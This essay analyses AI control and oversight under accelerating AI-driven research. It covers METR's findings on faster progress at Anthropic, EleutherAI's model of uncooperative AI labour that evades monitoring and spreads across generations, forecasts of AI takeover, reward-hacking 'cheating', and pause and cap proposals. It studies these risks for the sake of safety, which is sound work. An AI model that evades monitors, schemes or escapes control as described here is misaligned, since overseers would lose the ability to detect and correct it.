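The biggest reason to expect shorter doubling times is that AIs now help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up work on the next. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that recursive self-improvement also leaves less time to check each model before it helps build another.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. It based this partly on test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones that were better than any the public had seen. From October 2025, the scores rose about twice as steeply as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that about 80% of the speed-up came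 from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the following year, but it was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

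Internal models matter for the formula because a company has to control its strongest model before the public sees it. If that model is twice as capable as the best public one, the company has 3.6 months less than in the example.

The report surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

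Mowshowitz's forecast is a little slower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed development. He thinks people should prepare for both outcomes, because a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is as poor as one that works only if they happen later.

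Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months on the present course, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is very worried that people could lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months, according to *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report from Omni.

The 9.5 months in the first example fall inside both ranges only by coincidence, because the working-month limit was arbitrary. The forecasts also concern different events. AI could automate AI research while people still controlled it, and AIs could escape control before they had fully automated anything. OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research. On present evidence, a company that plans to rely on control should prepare for the possibility that its measures will fail within a year.

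### The race between oversight and evasion

AI can also speed up the work of overseeing AI. In 2026, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of whether oversight keeps up with AI development. The group knows of no earlier quantitative treatment of the question.

The model divides the AI work used to build future AIs into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work makes that harder. EleutherAI classifies each task separately, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. New AIs inherit data, tools and habits from old ones, so each kind of work tends to produce more of itself. The central estimate assumes both kinds do this equally well.

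Two flows connect the pools. Leakage is uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative AIs produce by accident, for example because they misunderstand the effects of a training method. Detection and repair work in the other direction, as people and cooperative AIs look for misbehaviour and fix some of what they find. AIs in the uncooperative pool develop ways to avoid being found. AI systems also become harder to monitor because they grow larger and do more complicated work.

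A stripped-down version shows how these forces balance. Let *q* be the uncooperative share of the labour, *l* the rate of leakage, and *f* the fraction of misbehaviour that people catch and correct. The uncooperative share of new work is then

(1 − *f*) × [*l* × (1 − *q*) + *q*]

With leakage of 5% and a corrected fraction of 20%, the uncooperative share settles at about 17%. Halving the leakage alone lowers it to 9%, and doubling the corrected fraction alone lowers it to 7%. If people correct nothing, even slight leakage eventually makes the whole pool uncooperative, because nothing becomes cooperative again. In EleutherAI's full model, the corrected fraction also falls as evasion outpaces monitoring, so the problem becomes harder to fix as it grows.

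In the central case, the uncooperative share starts at 5%, and developers observe half of that. The share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. It also ran the model with many other plausible values, and about 35% of those runs ended well.

EleutherAI measures time from parity, the point at which AI labour contributes as much to AI development as human labour. Among the runs that ended with an uncooperative share above 20%, the median crossed that level about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter crossed within about five months, and the fastest tenth at around parity. The central case is slower, passing 10% about 1.4 years after parity and taking more than five years to reach 20%.

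In the model, parity between AI and human contributions to research comes about a year after the starting point. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already be close to parity, because AI labour that doubles the speed of research contributes as much as the people do. The comparison is rough because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company and did not attribute all of the speed-up to AI.

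### What would keep the uncooperative share low

The share in the central case could fall below 10% by luck, if leakage is half what EleutherAI estimates or if uncooperative behaviour spreads about 30% less effectively than cooperative behaviour. Developers could also bring it below 10% by putting about three times as much effort into monitoring, relative to their spending on AI development, or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast repair would leave a share of about 8%, because people can't fix problems they haven't found.

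OpenAI says the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a large increase for one company in eight months. But EleutherAI's threefold figure is relative to total AI development effort, which was also growing.

Developers would get some warning in most of the bad runs. If they observe no more misbehaviour at parity than they do today, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%, and if they observe more, it falls to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same test gives 79% and 22%. But for every good run there is a bad run in which the rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a clean record never proves that things are going well. EleutherAI suggests preserving old models and testing them again with newer methods to find out how much the original tests missed.

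EleutherAI describes several parts of the model as crude. The model treats all of today's misbehaviour as the self-spreading kind, which is not yet true. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model also holds leakage, the speed of repair and the number of human researchers constant, assumes that nobody "corrects" good behaviour by mistake, and leaves out how companies or governments might respond as the problem grows. Several of its most important parameter values rest on weak evidence.

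The model's most important gap for the dispute about control is its assumption that people can only deal with misbehaviour they observe. EleutherAI acknowledges that control can also limit the harm from misbehaviour that nobody notices, for instance by restricting what the AI can access. An uncooperative share of 25% therefore does not mean a 25% chance of catastrophe. Good control might make such a share survivable, or a small share of very capable schemers might be enough to defeat control.

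No single moment is special in the model either. EleutherAI thinks it isn't enough for AIs to be trustworthy at the time of a handover, because the same forces keep acting afterwards. Its plain-language companion piece, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, says the most important thing to understand is what happens once misbehaviour can spread without human help.

Slower development would not automatically change the model's outcome, because EleutherAI measures progress by the growth of AI labour, not by calendar time. If monitoring and everything else slowed equally, the same events would take longer. But if AI labour grew a third as fast while people kept improving monitoring at the same rate, there would be three times as much improvement in monitoring for each step in AI labour's growth. In the central case, staying below 10% requires this threefold increase.

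EleutherAI makes a similar calculation for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a company's AI turns against it. It reads the scenario as implying leakage of about 90%. To hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%, monitoring and repair would then have to become 30 times as productive relative to AI's growth. In the scenario, the company slows down about tenfold and, by EleutherAI's estimate, also spends about ten times as much on safety. If research output rises with the square root of spending, together these give

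10 × √10 ≈ 32

Most of this gain comes from the slowdown.

### Can a cap hold capability still?

If capability stopped rising, the formula would no longer give a deadline. Models below the control limit would stay below it, and developers could keep improving their safety measures. Whether a cap would stop capability from rising depends on what it restricts.

In the most complete proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI call for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until people can develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Some well-known models already exceed the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 ×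 10²⁴, but people could keep using existing AI. To make cheating difficult, inspectors would monitor every site with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) or the equivalent.

A cap on computing power alone would not stop capability from growing, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After about 3.3 years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would take ten times as much computing power to train today. Capability would still approach the control limit, only more slowly. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

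*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further and argues that preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development altogether, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. It estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI methods, so laws could deter nearly all of them.

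That estimate assumed that progress depends on human effort. If AIs do much of the work, a research ban also has to cover what people ask existing models to do. The supplement warned that AIs able to automate parts of AI research would be easy to copy and would need much less hardware to run than to train. It gives this as one reason a halt gets harder every month. Scher and colleagues also hoped for a halt before AI could automate AI research, and by late 2026 there may have been little time left for that.

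A halt would have to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years. They concede that the political will for a worldwide halt did not exist, and that a halt would give up useful AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is much more dangerous.

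Even a perfect halt to AI development would not make control safe indefinitely. People would keep finding better ways to use existing models, which could bring those models closer to the point where control fails. The risk also adds up over time. If a controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over thirty years is about 26%. People would still need to use the time a halt gives them to replace control with something better.

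### Where to stop

Supporters of a halt disagree about how capable AIs should become before development stops. On the earlier scale, AIs become really useful for safety research at *U* and uncontrollable at *L*. Stopping below *U* is safest but leaves most of the research to people. Stopping between *U* and *L* would give controlled AIs the most time to help, but anyone aiming for that range could misjudge *L* and stop too late.

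MIRI would stop as early as possible. Greenblatt would probably also prefer an immediate restriction if it were feasible, but plans for cases where it isn't. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts these cases by their level of political will. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies gain one to three years. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company uses its lead of some months to work on safety. In Plan D, the company is unwilling to do even that, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

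Control could help in all four cases, but the cases differ enormously in how long it would have to last and what people could achieve in that time. A decade might be enough to develop a new science of alignment, while a few months would mostly allow people to apply existing methods.

Lucius, the commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* who called control a potential moral horror, wanted advocates of control to make a pause an explicit part of their strategy. The pause would hold back work on superintelligence while controlled AIs sped up alignment research. He doubted that control could lead to aligned superintelligence, because too many other things would also have to go right, but by seeking a pause, advocates would at least be trying to secure one of the most important.

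Someone, apparently at Redwood Research, repeated that control was never meant to be the whole plan. Another participant supported a pause in AI development but considered control useful either way, saying he would probably still want controlled AIs to help with research during a pause.

This seems right but incomplete, because Lucius's point affects the value of control. At the present rate of progress, even a very successful control programme that doubles the limit gains 3.6 months, but the same programme could provide a safety margin throughout a pause.

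### What the companies proposed in late 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants the law to slow down the most advanced companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. EleutherAI had independently suggested a similar measure, using older, better-tested AIs instead of the newest ones for AI development.

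EleutherAI assumes that a major new model appears about every six months. If each such wait added its full length to that cycle, progress would take about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, and the 9.5 months in the first example would become 13 or 14. The real gain would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which presumably makes up for much of the lost time. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

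A short delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a particular weakness. Anthropic's six weeks are for security and alignment work, and the forecast of two to three days doesn't include the benefits of that work. But the delay barely extends the time before models pass the control limit.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a cap. At the end of November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. This arrangement is attractive for control because safeguards would have to be in place before AI became more capable than the current limit allowed. Companies would still have to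 agree on how to measure capability and judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI suggested perplexity for the measurement. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means a better predictor. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published its own record on this measure and asked other companies to do the same.

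Jared Kaplan of Anthropic did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that companies could easily manipulate it. A model can become much better at programming or hacking through later training without getting better at predicting ordinary text. The reverse can happen too, as Habryka's example of text prediction suggests.

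Kaplan also warned that a cap on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Christiano and Greenblatt blame this training for much of the cheating in current models, so companies that obeyed the cap might keep making their models more capable by the method most likely to make them untrustworthy.
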